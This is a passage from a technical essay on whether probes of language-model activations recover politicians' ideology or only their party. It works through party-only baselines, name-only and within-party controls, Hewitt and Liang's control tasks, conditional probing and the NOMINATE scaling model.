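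3. A bare party label gives everyone in a party the same value. It captures all the variance between the parties and none of the variance within them, which is a share of $(pq/4)/(1/12) = 3pq$. The correlation is the square root of this share, $\sqrt{3pq}$.

For two equal parties this gives 0.866, slightly more than any single head reached in the lawmaker experiment.

If a probe separates the parties but orders their members at random, its predicted ranks also have a variance of 1/12. The correlation is then $pq/4$ divided by 1/12, or $3pq$, which is 0.75 for parties of equal size.

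If the probe also gets some of the order within the parties right, the correlation rises. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the rank correlations inside the two parties. The first party's ranks cover a stretch of width $p$, so they have a variance of $p^2/12$, and the party makes up a share $p$ of the members. It therefore adds $p^3 w_1$, and the total is

$$\rho = 3pq + p^3 w_1 + q^3 w_2$$

When both parties are perfectly ordered ($w_1 = w_2 = 1$), this equals 1, as it should. If the parties are the same size, a correlation of 0.854 implies an average within-party correlation of about 0.42, which is well above zero but only about half of 0.854.

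The assumption of no overlap holds for recent Congresses. Pew Research Center's *The polarization in today’s Congress has roots that go back decades* (2014), which the centre later updated with scores up to 2022, found no overlap between the parties' DW-NOMINATE scores in the House since 2002 or in the Senate since 2004. The parties' shares of seats hardly affect the two benchmarks. The combined split in the 116th Congress was close to even, because the Democrats held the House and the Republicans the Senate, and a split of 55 to 45 would only lower the benchmarks to 0.862 and 0.743. Voteview's *Data* (2026), the documentation of the database that publishes DW-NOMINATE, describes a file with the size of each party in every Congress, so anyone who reports a probe's correlation could report the exact party-only figure alongside it.

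Perfect separation is the weakest assumption. If a probe misclassifies a random share $e$ of each party and orders the members on each side at random, the correlation is $0.75(1 - 2e)$ for parties of equal size. If $e$ is 2%, party alone gives a correlation of 0.72, and the probe needs a within-party correlation of about 0.55 among the members it classifies correctly to reach 0.854. The estimate of 0.42 is therefore probably a little too low.

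Kim and colleagues also report that the best heads have an $R^2$ of 0.82 to 0.83, where $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the scores themselves that a probe accounts for. A party label would probably do better here too. Pew's averages for House members in 2021–22 were about −0.38 for Democrats and 0.51 for Republicans. If the parties are equal in size, this gap produces a variance of 0.198, so the label has an $R^2$ of $0.198/(0.198 + s^2)$, where $s$ is the standard deviation within each party. This equals 0.83 if $s$ is 0.20, but a spread that large would make the parties overlap. If the scores are roughly normal, the most extreme of about 220 members lies about 2.75 standard deviations from the party average, so the two parties would already meet at an $s$ of 0.16, where the label's $R^2$ is 0.89. The probes may still contain information beyond party, since noise elsewhere could lower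 their $R^2$, but an $R^2$ of 0.83 is not evidence that they do.

### Reversing the letters of a name

Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a thesis from Brown University, tested how much a politician's name yields when the task has nothing to do with politics. The prompt asks the model to reverse the characters in the name and to output only the reversed string. The politicians, the DW-NOMINATE scores and the probes are the same as in the lawmaker experiment. Nourji also ran the original political prompt for comparison, on two newer models as well as Llama 2. These are the correlations for the best head in each case, with the within-party correlation that each implies if the parties are equal and perfectly separated:

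| | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political prompt | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| Name-only prompt | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| Implied within-party correlation, political prompt | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Implied within-party correlation, name-only prompt | 0.08 | −0.27 | −0.23 |

Between 77% and 90% of the original correlation remains in a task about spelling. Nourji concludes that associations with the politician's identity, such as party, public profile or reputation, probably drive some of the signal, so the control "limits the claim that the probes isolate an abstract representation of ideology". Nourji still thinks that the political wording adds something beyond name recognition, partly because the two prompts favour somewhat different heads. Rankings of all heads by how well they predict the scores correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 between Congresses, but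 at most 0.62 between the political and name-only prompts.

The last row of the table supports a stronger reading than Nourji's, that the name-only probes may have found little except party. For Llama 2, almost no within-party order is left. The negative values for the other two models probably arise because the probes put some members in the wrong party, not because they reverse the order within parties. By the formula above, a random error rate of 4 to 5% with no within-party order would produce totals of 0.68 or 0.69. More errors combined with some correct ordering would produce the same totals, so this remains a guess until someone calculates the within-party figures.

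A probe that separates the parties perfectly but orders members randomly within each party would score only 0.75. Fewer party errors alone therefore can't explain the scores of 0.833 to 0.881 with the political prompt. The activations from that prompt must also contain information that distinguishes members of the same party.

It is less clear whether that something is ideology, and the gap between the two prompts doesn't measure this. Within each prompt, only the name varies, so everything either probe decodes comes from the name. The gap of 0.08 to 0.20 shows how much more of this information reaches the last token, where Nourji records the activations, when the model is about to write a political statement than when it is about to write the final letter of the name. Heads that carried political facts to that position would do little to help predict the letter. It would be fairer to compare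 activations recorded at the name itself under both prompts.

Names can also indicate party even if the model doesn't recognize the person. According to Pew, nearly half of House Democrats in 2021–22 were Black, Hispanic, or Asian or Pacific Islander, and a name often hints at a person's ethnicity or gender. Nourji lists names of people who aren't politicians among the missing controls. Invented names with the same mix of backgrounds would work as this control, because a probe that sorted them into Democrats and Republicans would be responding to demographics. Nourji also lists analyses that control for party as missing, and notes that all three models are small.

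### Agreement within each party

Calculating the correlation between predicted and true scores separately within each party removes the advantage that party membership gives a probe. Kim and colleagues give their correlations for all 552 lawmakers together. Studies that scored politicians from a model's answers, rather than its activations, have reported both overall and within-party correlations, and the difference is large.

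Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, worked with ChatGPT-3.5 and the 102 senators of the 116th Congress. For each of the 5,151 possible pairs they asked which senator is more liberal. For two Republicans they asked which is more conservative, because ChatGPT often replied that neither was liberal. They put every question three times and converted the answers into a scale with the Bradley-Terry model, which was designed for contests between players:

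$$\log \frac{\Pr(i \text{ beats } j)}{\Pr(j \text{ beats } i)} = \lambda_i - \lambda_j$$

"Beats" means that ChatGPT picks senator $i$ as the more conservative, and $\lambda_i$ is that senator's position on the scale. A gap of 1 between two senators corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1. Wu and colleagues built a second scale the same way by asking which of two senators is more likely to support gun control.

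| Correlation | All senators | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's ideology scale with DW-NOMINATE | 0.967 | 0.838 | 0.649 |
| ChatGPT's ideology scale with its gun control scale | −0.943 | −0.570 | −0.684 |

The prompts stated each senator's party and state, as in "(D-VT)", so ChatGPT didn't have to recall each senator's party. By the rough estimate above, the party label alone would have an ordinary correlation of about 0.94 with DW-NOMINATE (the square root of 0.89), and the 0.967 should be compared with that. The second row is another example of the same problem. Ideology and support for gun control are distinct, and ChatGPT places many senators differently on the two scales. Across the whole Senate, however, the scales look nearly interchangeable, as Wu and colleagues point out, because the parties are so far apart on both.

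O'Hagan and Schein (2024), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, found a similar pattern when they had GPT-3.5 assign numbers to the senators of an earlier Congress. The correlation with DW-NOMINATE was 0.97 overall, and 0.83 and 0.72 within the two parties. They write that the ease of separating Democrats from Republicans "substantially" drives the overall figure. Schein also co-authored the lawmaker experiment, and the results for its probes could be broken down by party just as easily. The problem also occurs in multiparty systems. *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.963 for 225 members of the Swiss parliament, although the model placed the Social Democrats further right than their votes suggest and was worse at distinguishing among them than among members of other parties.

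The same prediction errors lower a correlation more when the true scores lie close together, as they do within a party, so a lower correlation there doesn't by itself mean that the model predicts less accurately. With Pew's party averages and a standard deviation of 0.15 within each party, prediction errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 would give a correlation of 0.98 overall and 0.83 within a party. The figure of 0.838 among Democrats is therefore about what a fairly accurate scale would produce. The 0.649 among Republicans requires larger errors, or a real disagreement about what the scale measures.

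Within-party correlations also have confounds, including region. Pew put Southern House Republicans at an average of about 0.57 in 2021–22 and other House Republicans at about 0.46, with about 42% of the party coming from the South. If the standard deviation within the party is again 0.15, knowing only whether a Republican is a Southerner gives a correlation of about 0.36 with the score. For Democrats the correlation is almost zero, since the two averages are −0.383 and −0.381. Region therefore can't explain all of an average within-party correlation of 0.42, but a probe could get part of it from home states. A stricter test would also compare members from the same region.

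### Votes, reputations and views

The Republican senators on whom ChatGPT and DW-NOMINATE disagree most are well known. These are their positions when each scale ranks the senators from most to least conservative:

| Senator | DW-NOMINATE | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Chuck Grassley | 48th | 8th |
| Lindsey Graham | 45th | 11th |
| Mitch McConnell | 38th | 2nd |

Wu and colleagues attribute such gaps to public stances towards Donald Trump and his nominees, which votes don't reflect in the same way. They take the gaps as evidence that ChatGPT isn't simply repeating published scores. That seems right, since a repeated score would not be off by 40 places. ChatGPT had certainly encountered the scores, or at least descriptions of them, because it could define these measures correctly when asked.

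ChatGPT's scale agrees with what politically engaged people think of a senator at least as closely as it agrees with how the senator votes. Wu and colleagues compared the scale with DW-NOMINATE, which is based on votes, with a survey in which 1,110 political activists judged pairs of senators, and with a measure that infers ideology from campaign donations. They calculated partial correlations, which show how strongly two measures agree after accounting for the others. Across all senators, the partial correlation was 0.621 with the activists' judgements and 0.441 with DW-NOMINATE. Among Republicans, the figures were 0.678 and 0.467.

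Some evidence also suggests that the model stores specific views. In 2022, 15 Republican senators voted for the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, a gun control law. These votes can't have been in ChatGPT's training data, which ended in September 2021. Among 45 Republicans, the gun control scale predicted who would vote for the law after controlling for DW-NOMINATE. A model that had stored only parties and published ideology scores could not have done this. ChatGPT may have relied on reports of the senators' earlier positions on guns, but that can reasonably be described as storing their views.

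ChatGPT's answers show that within-party information can exist in a language model, so it is reasonable to look for it with a probe. They don't show what a probe would find in a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues describe ChatGPT as based on a network of 175 billion, and a larger model can store many more facts about minor politicians. Senators are also better known than most House members, who make up the bulk of the 552.

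### Have party and ideology merged?

A defender of ideology probes can reply that separating party from ideology makes little sense in today's Congress. Kim and colleagues cite research on partisan sorting, in which American liberals became Democrats and conservatives became Republicans. Pew counts about two dozen moderates in Congress, down from more than 160 in 1971–72. It also quotes Keith Poole, who helped develop the NOMINATE method, as describing recent voting as "near-parliamentary", with almost every issue dividing members along liberal-conservative lines. On this view, a probe that recovers party has recovered most of ideology, and subtracting party would remove what the probe should measure.

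This is a good reply for some purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot's essays lean towards one side of American politics can use a partisan scale, and may even prefer one. Calling the scale partisan, as Tam does, would be more accurate, but the readings would mostly be the same.

The merger of party and ideology in the 116th Congress doesn't support the claim that models represent ideology. It makes that Congress a poor place to test the claim, because when two explanations predict the same scores for nearly everyone, a good fit supports both equally. The merger is also specific to one country and one period. In the House of 1971–72, 144 Republicans were less conservative than the most conservative Democrat, and 52 Democrats were less liberal than the most liberal Republican. Language models also train on text from and about that period, so they need not treat party and ideology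 as one concept.

The 1971 House would make a much better test. Party labels predict DW-NOMINATE far less well there, so a probe that still did well would have to use something else. Nourji tested earlier Congresses, but only those of 1999 to 2005, when the parties' scores overlapped for only a handful of members. The best heads scored 0.798 to 0.874 on them, about the same as on the 116th. Many members of the 1971 House are obscure, however, so a low score could simply mean that the model has little information about them. Researchers would first have to check whether the model recognizes them, as the Spanish audit did. Region would also be a strong cue that a probe could use instead of ideology, since Southern House Democrats averaged −0.144 and other House Democrats −0.388.

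### Members who don't fit their party

Some members still hold views that their party label would not predict. Political scientists call such people cross-pressured. Joe Manchin and Bob Casey were Democratic senators who described themselves as pro-life, and the Republicans Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski describe themselves as pro-choice. ChatGPT's answers place Collins and Murkowski among the Democrats on Wu and colleagues' abortion scale. On guns, they rank Pat Toomey, who supported background checks, as the Republican most favourable to gun control, and Bernie Sanders only in the middle of the Democrats.

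Researchers could use such cross-pressured members to test what a probe has learned, for example by training one probe on positions on abortion and another on positions on guns. If both probes detect only party, each will place Casey with ordinary Democrats. If the activations contain his views, the abortion probe should place him closer to the Republicans, while the gun probe should still place him among the Democrats. That result would be more convincing if the researchers left all cross-pressured members out of the training data.

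Sanders is useful for separating votes from reputation. DW-NOMINATE puts him closer to the centre than Warren because he sometimes votes against the Democrats, while both the activists and ChatGPT rank him among the two most liberal senators. A probe trained on DW-NOMINATE that still places him at the far left is probably picking up his reputation. One senator is weak evidence, since any probe makes errors, but researchers could test whether the probe's errors across all senators go in the direction of the activists' judgements. The errors should not follow that pattern if the model had merely memorised the published scores.

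Politicians who leave their party offer another test, because their name stays the same while their label changes. Voteview's *Data* (2021) explains that members normally keep one DW-NOMINATE score for their whole career, but those who switch parties may receive a second identifier and a separate score. Justin Amash of Michigan left the Republicans in mid-2019 and belonged to neither party's caucus for most of his final term. The lawmaker prompt contains a year, so a researcher could run it for Amash with 2018 and again with 2020. If the probe's score moved sharply towards the centre, that would suggest the probe follows the party label, unless his votes had moved as well. A real change in voting is harder to rule out for members who join the opposing party, because they often start voting with their new colleagues.

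## Control tasks and selectivity

A probe might find topic, party or identity in a model's activations. But a probe is itself a trained predictor, and it can score well by memorising its training examples, in which case its score reflects the probe more than the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing for this by training the same probe on a second task that it can solve only by memorising, and measuring how well it does.

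### Random tags for words

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb, an adjective and so on. The probe takes the activation for one word from ELMo, an early language model, and chooses among 45 tags. The control task works as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Give each of these words a random tag, drawing common tags more often so that the tags are about as frequent as in the real task.
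3. Label every occurrence of a word with its random tag, whatever the sentence. If "dog" draws the tag for adverbs, every "dog" in the corpus counts as an adverb.
4. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and test it on other sentences.
5. Subtract its accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Knowing grammar doesn't help with the control task, because the tags are random. The probe has to recognise each word from its activation and remember the tag. Hewitt and Liang report these accuracies, in per cent:

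| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network is no better than the linear probe at real tagging, and it also learns 93% of the random tags. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, since a probe that can memorise arbitrary tags could have memorised the real ones too. Cutting the network to 10 hidden units lowers its control score by 12 points but barely lowers its accuracy on the real task.

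The linear probe's 71.2% is its accuracy on the control task, where memorising is the only option. The probe may have solved the real task in some other way, so the 71.2% doesn't mean that it memorised 71 of its 97 points there. For the same reason, selectivity doesn't measure how much of a score is genuine.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify in the first layer, which helps with both tasks. Something similar could happen with political probes. Tam's AUC rises through the early layers, and a control task at each layer would show whether authors also become easier to recognise.

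Flexible probes can also build a category out of separate pieces of information. The large network often tagged "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, which the linear probe did much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network combined two cues, that the word is part of a name and that it looks plural. A political probe could likewise combine a member's home state, gender and office into an estimate of ideology that the model never computes. Even a linear probe can do some of this by adding up the cues.

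### What random labels cannot reveal

A probe can have high selectivity even if it detects only a confound. Suppose a probe on the lawmaker data has found party and nothing else. With two equally large parties, its correlation with DW-NOMINATE would be about 0.75. If a researcher then shuffles the scores among all 552 members and retrains the probe, the correlation drops to about zero, because the shuffled scores are unrelated to ideology, party, home state or fame. The probe's selectivity is therefore about 0.75, which looks excellent. Random labels can expose a probe that memorises, but not one that relies on a confound. For ideology, Barez and colleagues go too far when they write in their survey that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

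The method also needs the same items to occur in the training and test data. As Hewitt and Liang point out, control accuracy can't exceed the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus some lucky guesses on the rest. Most words in a test sentence do occur in training, but none of the test lawmakers in the lawmaker experiment do. Their random scores are unrelated to anything in the training half, so any probe's control correlation is guaranteed to average zero, even if the probe is large enough to memorise the training half perfectly.

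Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict from two country names whether the countries share a border, then repeated the training with randomly permuted labels. Across six models, the probes had an accuracy of 0.81 to 0.87 on the real labels and 0.49 to 0.52 on the permuted ones. Chance on a yes-or-no question is 0.5, so the reported selectivity is just the real accuracy minus a constant and adds no information about the probes.

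Tweets are different, because Tam's random split would have put nearly every author in both the training and test sets. A researcher could assign each member of Congress a random party, label all of that member's tweets with it and retrain the probe. This is the original control task with authors in place of words. A control AUC near 0.5 would mean the probe can't recognise authors well enough to benefit, so the lack of a grouped split would matter little. If the control AUC were 0.8, the original probe could have achieved much of its 0.935 by learning how individual members write.

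Even a linear probe could learn an arbitrary party label for each of the 535 members of Congress if each member's tweets clustered tightly enough. Tam's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and in that many dimensions a flat boundary can divide almost any set of 535 points into any two groups.

### Shuffled and transformed scores

Kim and colleagues considered a related worry, that the attention heads may contain so much information that a linear probe could predict any systematic label from them. They retrained their probes on three altered versions of the DW-NOMINATE score $y$ and got these Spearman correlations:

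| Target | Llama 2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score, $y$ | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Randomly shuffled | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| Sine, $\sin(10y)$ | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.558 |
| Cube, $y^3$ | 0.842 | 0.841 | 0.860 |

They describe the 0.15 for shuffled scores as chance performance. For a single head, chance is zero. However, picking the best of 1,024 heads on pure noise would give roughly 0.15:

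1. In a test half of 276 members, the Spearman correlation between two unrelated rankings varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{275}$, or about 0.060.
2. Averaging the two halves reduces this to $0.060/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.043, if the halves are independent.
3. The largest of 1,024 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean.
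4. The best head should therefore score about 3.25 × 0.043, or 0.14.

This figure is rough. The two halves are not fully independent, since each half's labels are used once for training and once for testing. If both halves always gave the same result, the best head would reach about 0.20. But many heads carry similar information, so 1,024 heads amount to fewer than 1,024 independent draws, which lowers the maximum. Kim and colleagues don't explicitly say that 0.15 is the best head's score, but it's hard to see what else would produce it.

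Selection inflates the real scores much less. For a true correlation $\rho$ measured on $n$ people, the standard deviation of the measured correlation is roughly $(1-\rho^2)/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.012 for $\rho = 0.85$ and $n = 552$. Since 3.25 standard deviations come to only 0.04, subtracting 0.15 from 0.854 would overcorrect. A researcher can remove the inflation by choosing the head on one part of the data and reporting its score on another.

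The sine transformation scrambles the scale without making it random. As $y$ goes from −1 to 1, $\sin(10y)$ rises and falls several times, so members with very different scores can get the same label. Kim and colleagues take the drop to about 0.55 as evidence that linear probes can't fit every systematic label, which seems right. But 0.55 is far above 0.15, and party could explain most of the difference. Pew's party averages are −0.38 for Democrats and 0.51 for Republicans, which give sine labels of 0.61 and −0.93, so the labels still separate the parties to some extent.

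How well they do so depends on the spread within each party. If the scores are normally distributed around Pew's averages with a standard deviation of 0.12, a party label alone has an ordinary correlation of 0.53 with the sine labels. For a probe that reproduced every member's DW-NOMINATE score exactly, the correlation would be 0.56, ignoring the sign. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the figures are 0.35 and 0.38. Either way, a party detector and a perfect ideology scale would get nearly the same result, so the sine check can't distinguish between them.

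Cubing the scores doesn't change the order of the members, so the rank correlations hardly move. The $R^2$, however, falls from 0.82–0.83 to 0.60–0.63. Cubing stretches the differences among more extreme members. Scores of 0.4 and 0.6, for example, become 0.064 and 0.216, and a probe that tracks only party can't tell such members apart. On the same assumptions as before, the party label alone would have an $R^2$ of 0.55 to 0.64 with the cubed scores, while an exact copy of the original scores would have an $R^2$ of 0.80 to 0.84. The probes are closer to the party label, but this is only suggestive, because ordinary prediction errors would also lower the $R^2$ of a probe that tracks ideology.

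### Controls that keep the confound

A more useful control removes the link to ideology but keeps the link to the suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) studies a non-political problem, but its two controls can serve as a template. Mehrafarin and Konstas had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason step by step about a question. They then copied the activation from each token of this reasoning into another run, in which the model answered the same question directly, and recorded whether the answer was correct. Their probe predicts from an activation whether copying it will lead to the correct answer.

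The confound here is position. Activations from early in the reasoning lead to the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by estimating where an activation comes from. Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all activations for one question on the same side of the split, but the same positions occur on both sides. This allowed them to build the following controls:

- The origin control gives all activations at the same position one random label. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising positions, just as Hewitt and Liang's probe had to recognise words.
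- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but which questions succeed there becomes random. A probe can do better than chance only by predicting the success rate of each position.

Across 25 reasoning tasks, the Llama probe's average AUC was 0.836 on the real labels, 0.615 on the origin control and 0.552 on the within-position control. Success rates by position therefore explain little of the probe's performance.

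In the lawmaker experiment, a probe can rely on party instead of ideological position. To test for this, a researcher would shuffle the DW-NOMINATE scores among the Democrats and, separately, among the Republicans, then retrain all the probes. Every member keeps a score typical of their party, but the order within each party becomes random. A probe that perfectly separates two parties of equal size would score about 0.75 on this control.

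Selecting the best of 1,024 heads would raise the control score somewhat. The order within the parties contributes only a quarter of the overall correlation, so the standard deviation is about 0.25 × 0.043, or 0.011. The best head would therefore gain about 0.035, or 0.05 if the two halves always gave the same result. The best control score should be at most about 0.80. The real best heads scored 0.846 to 0.861, so they would probably pass. Unlike the party-only calculation, this control doesn't require parties of equal size or perfect separation, because any mistakes the probes make about party also affect the control score. Repeating the shuffle 1,000 times, and choosing the best head again each time, would show the range of scores that party and selection can produce together.

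The same recipe works for other confounds:

| Control | What stays intact | What a high control score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle scores among all members | Nothing | Selection over many probes, or test data in the training set |
| Shuffle scores within each party | Party | Party alone can produce most of the real score |
| Shuffle scores within each party and region | Party and region | These two together can produce most of it |
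| Shuffle party labels among tweets on the same topic | Each topic's share of Republican tweets | Topic alone can produce most of it |
| Give each author a random party, then split the tweets at random | Author identity | The probe can recognise authors |

Shuffling scores within groups fails as a control when the groups are too small. If a researcher shuffles scores among senators of the same party and state, a state's only Democratic senator keeps their original score. The probe's performance on the control task then rises towards its performance on the real task for reasons unrelated to the confound.

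Researchers could also train probes on the same activations with real labels for other attributes, such as a member's home region or fame, measured for instance by the number of news articles. If the heads that predict DW-NOMINATE best also predict fame and region best, they probably carry a general profile of the person. This would test discriminant validity in Jacobs and Wallach's sense and complement Nourji's name-only control, which changes the prompt rather than the prediction target. But a head can carry several kinds of information in different directions, so a high score for region doesn't show that the ideology probe uses region. To find out, researchers would have to check the ideology probe's errors, for example whether it places Southern Republicans too far to the right.

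Another baseline is a model with the same architecture but random weights. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's context-reading layers with untrained ones, a linear probe still reached 96.3% on real tags, compared with 97.2% with the trained layers. Most of the score evidently came from the words themselves rather than from what those layers had learned.

An untrained Llama contains no facts about politicians, so a probe on its activations could use only what the names reveal, such as gender or ethnicity. A low score would show that the original result depends on what the model learned in training, including which party people belong to. For tweets, an untrained model's activations still encode the words in scrambled form, so a probe on them would work somewhat like a word-count baseline.

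### Does a control task measure the probe or the model?

Hewitt and Liang wrote that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption on GPT-2, an older language model with 117 million parameters. They compared two ordinary probes with a prompting method, which trains a prefix of 200 artificial tokens that gets GPT-2 itself to output the tag. They also ran everything on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. These are the accuracies in per cent:

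| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Random tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Neural network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

Control accuracy fell for all three methods between the two versions of GPT-2, from 74.48% to 7.66% for prompting. It would have been the same for both versions if it depended only on the probe, so Li and colleagues conclude that it also depends on the representations. A likely reason is that training makes words easier to tell apart, which helps with memorising arbitrary tags for them.

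The best method also depends on which baseline is used. Prompting has the lowest selectivity, at 19.80, compared with 24.43 for the neural network and 40.81 for logistic regression. But it performs best on the random GPT-2, where a good probe should find nothing. Its accuracy there is 13.14%, barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag.

Comparing selectivity across models is therefore risky. A larger model may represent individual members of Congress more distinctly, which would raise the score on a control with random labels per author. Its selectivity would then be lower even if it represented ideology as well as a smaller model did. This objection is weaker within a single model. If a probe can learn a random party for each author, author identity is a possible explanation for its score on the real task, whether that ability comes from the probe or the model. Hewitt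 and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose performance depends partly on their materials.

### Measuring information beyond party

Other researchers have tried to make probing more rigorous with information theory. Voita and Titov, for example, proposed an approach in 2020 that uses the minimum description length. According to Barez and colleagues' summary, it favours probes that are both accurate and simple, and treats a property as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it.

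A probe can be judged by how much it shortens the message needed to send a list of labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender describes the probe and then corrects its mistakes. For 552 members of two equally large parties, sending the party labels without a probe takes 552 bits. If a probe is right 98% of the time, the corrections take about 78 bits. If describing the probe takes another 100 bits, the total is about 178. A probe that memorises the labels does not shorten the message, because its description is as long as the list.

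Description length therefore penalises memorising, but it doesn't rule out confounds. A single direction that separates Democrats from Republicans is simple and accurate, so a probe that detects party rather than ideology would score very well.

Mutual information is more useful here, because a researcher can subtract what the confound contributes. The mutual information $I(Y;R)$ is the number of bits by which knowing the activation $R$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) compares this with the information that remains after a control function $c$ has processed the activation. Since processing can lose information but never add any,

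$$I(Y;R) \geq I(Y;c(R))$$

The paper focuses on functions that remove a word's context, so that the difference between the results with and without context shows how much the context contributes. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, also from 2020, connects this to Hewitt and Liang's approach, arguing that controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent, provided that the control is random.

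For ideology, a non-random control function is more informative. Suppose $c$ discards everything in the activation except the member's party, $P$. The difference between the two sides is then

$$I(Y;R) - I(Y;P) = I(Y;R \mid P) = H(Y \mid P) - H(Y \mid P,R)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about $Y$ once the quantities after the bar are known. The result is the information that the activation adds for someone who already knows the party. Estimating it is known as conditional probing.

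Suppose a Congress is split equally into far left, moderate left, moderate right and far right, and the two left-wing groups are the Democrats. Identifying a member's group takes 2 bits of information, and party supplies 1 of them. An activation that encodes only party provides 1 bit about the group, but adds nothing once party is known. An activation that identifies the group provides 2 bits, and still adds 1 once party is known.

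In practice, a researcher trains one predictor on party alone and another on party and the activation together, then compares them on held-out members. For scores like DW-NOMINATE, a formula from Liétard and colleagues can be adapted. They measured success at predicting coordinates and population sizes by the error reduction,

$$1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}$$

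where the control task used permuted targets. Conditional probing would put the error of the party-only predictor in the denominator instead.

The error reduction depends heavily on which baseline error is the denominator. With Pew's party averages and a standard deviation of 0.15 within each party, predicting the party average for everyone gives a mean squared error of 0.15², or 0.0225. If adding the activations reduces this to 0.0185, the error reduction is 0.18, about what a within-party correlation of 0.42 would produce (0.42² is 0.18). Predicting the average of the whole Congress, which is the best possible prediction when scores are fully shuffled, gives an error of about 0.22. Against that baseline, the same predictions have an error reduction of 0.92.

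The second predictor needs the party label too. The label alone would probably have a higher $R^2$ than the lawmaker probes, so in a direct comparison the probes would seem to add nothing, even if they had correctly recovered some of the order within each party.

Conditioning on party assigns to party everything that party and ideology have in common, so it may understate how much a model represents about ideology. A positive result can also come from region or reputation, but a researcher can add these to the baseline along with party. The method also works for tweets, where the baseline would contain topic labels or word counts and the activations would have to improve on that baseline.

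## What congressional roll-call scores measure

DW-NOMINATE scores are estimated from roll-call votes, so even a probe that perfectly ranked the members of each party by these scores would measure their ideology only to the extent that their votes reflect it.

### From votes to positions

The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal published the first version of NOMINATE in 1985. It puts members and votes on the same line. Each member has one position on it. Each roll-call vote has two, one for what happens if the yeas win and one for what happens if the nays win, which is often that the law stays as it is. Members usually vote for the nearer outcome, with some randomness. In one dimension, the chance that member $i$ votes yea on vote $j$ is

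$$\Pr(\text{yea}) = \Phi\left(\beta\left[e^{-\frac{1}{2}w^2(x_i-y_j)^2} - e^{-\frac{1}{2}w^2(x_i-n_j)^2}\right]\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the member's position, and $y_j$ and $n_j$ are the positions of the yea and nay outcomes. Each exponential is the value of an outcome to the member. It equals 1 if the outcome is at her own position and falls along a bell curve as the distance grows. The cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi$, turns the difference between the two values into a probability, so a difference of zero gives 50%. The constant $\beta$ sets how closely votes follow positions, and $w$ sets how quickly value falls with distance.

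Suppose a bill would move policy from 0.3 to −0.3, with $\beta = 6$ and $w = 1$ (round numbers for illustration):

| Member's position | Value of yea outcome | Value of nay outcome | Chance of a yea |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.995 | 0.783 | 90% |
| 0 | 0.956 | 0.956 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.726 | 0.980 | 6% |

Nobody knows these positions beforehand, so a computer estimates them from a table of who voted how, adjusting them all until the recorded votes are as probable as possible. It does not use the text of the bills. Members who often vote together end up close together, and researchers call the line liberal to conservative because well-known liberals land at one end and well-known conservatives at the other.

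DW-NOMINATE summarises legislators' voting behaviour. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that roll-call scaling in general measures a pattern of expressed positions, not inner beliefs. It also notes that a person can look moderate either by holding centrist views on everything or by holding strongly liberal views on some issues and strongly conservative views on others. A single number can't distinguish between these two cases.

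The full model has a second dimension, which enters the formula as a second squared distance with a smaller weight. In the mid-twentieth century it mainly separated Southern Democrats from Northern ones on civil rights. It does little to help predict recent votes, because positions on different issues now tend to go together. *L(u)PIN* (Kato, Purnomo and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Japanese politics, gives the example of an American legislator who opposes gun regulation and most likely opposes abortion and affirmative action too. Most researchers therefore drop the second dimension, as Kim and colleagues did. A probe trained on the first dimension alone is not trained to distinguish between members who differ only on the second.

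### Where votes and ideology come apart

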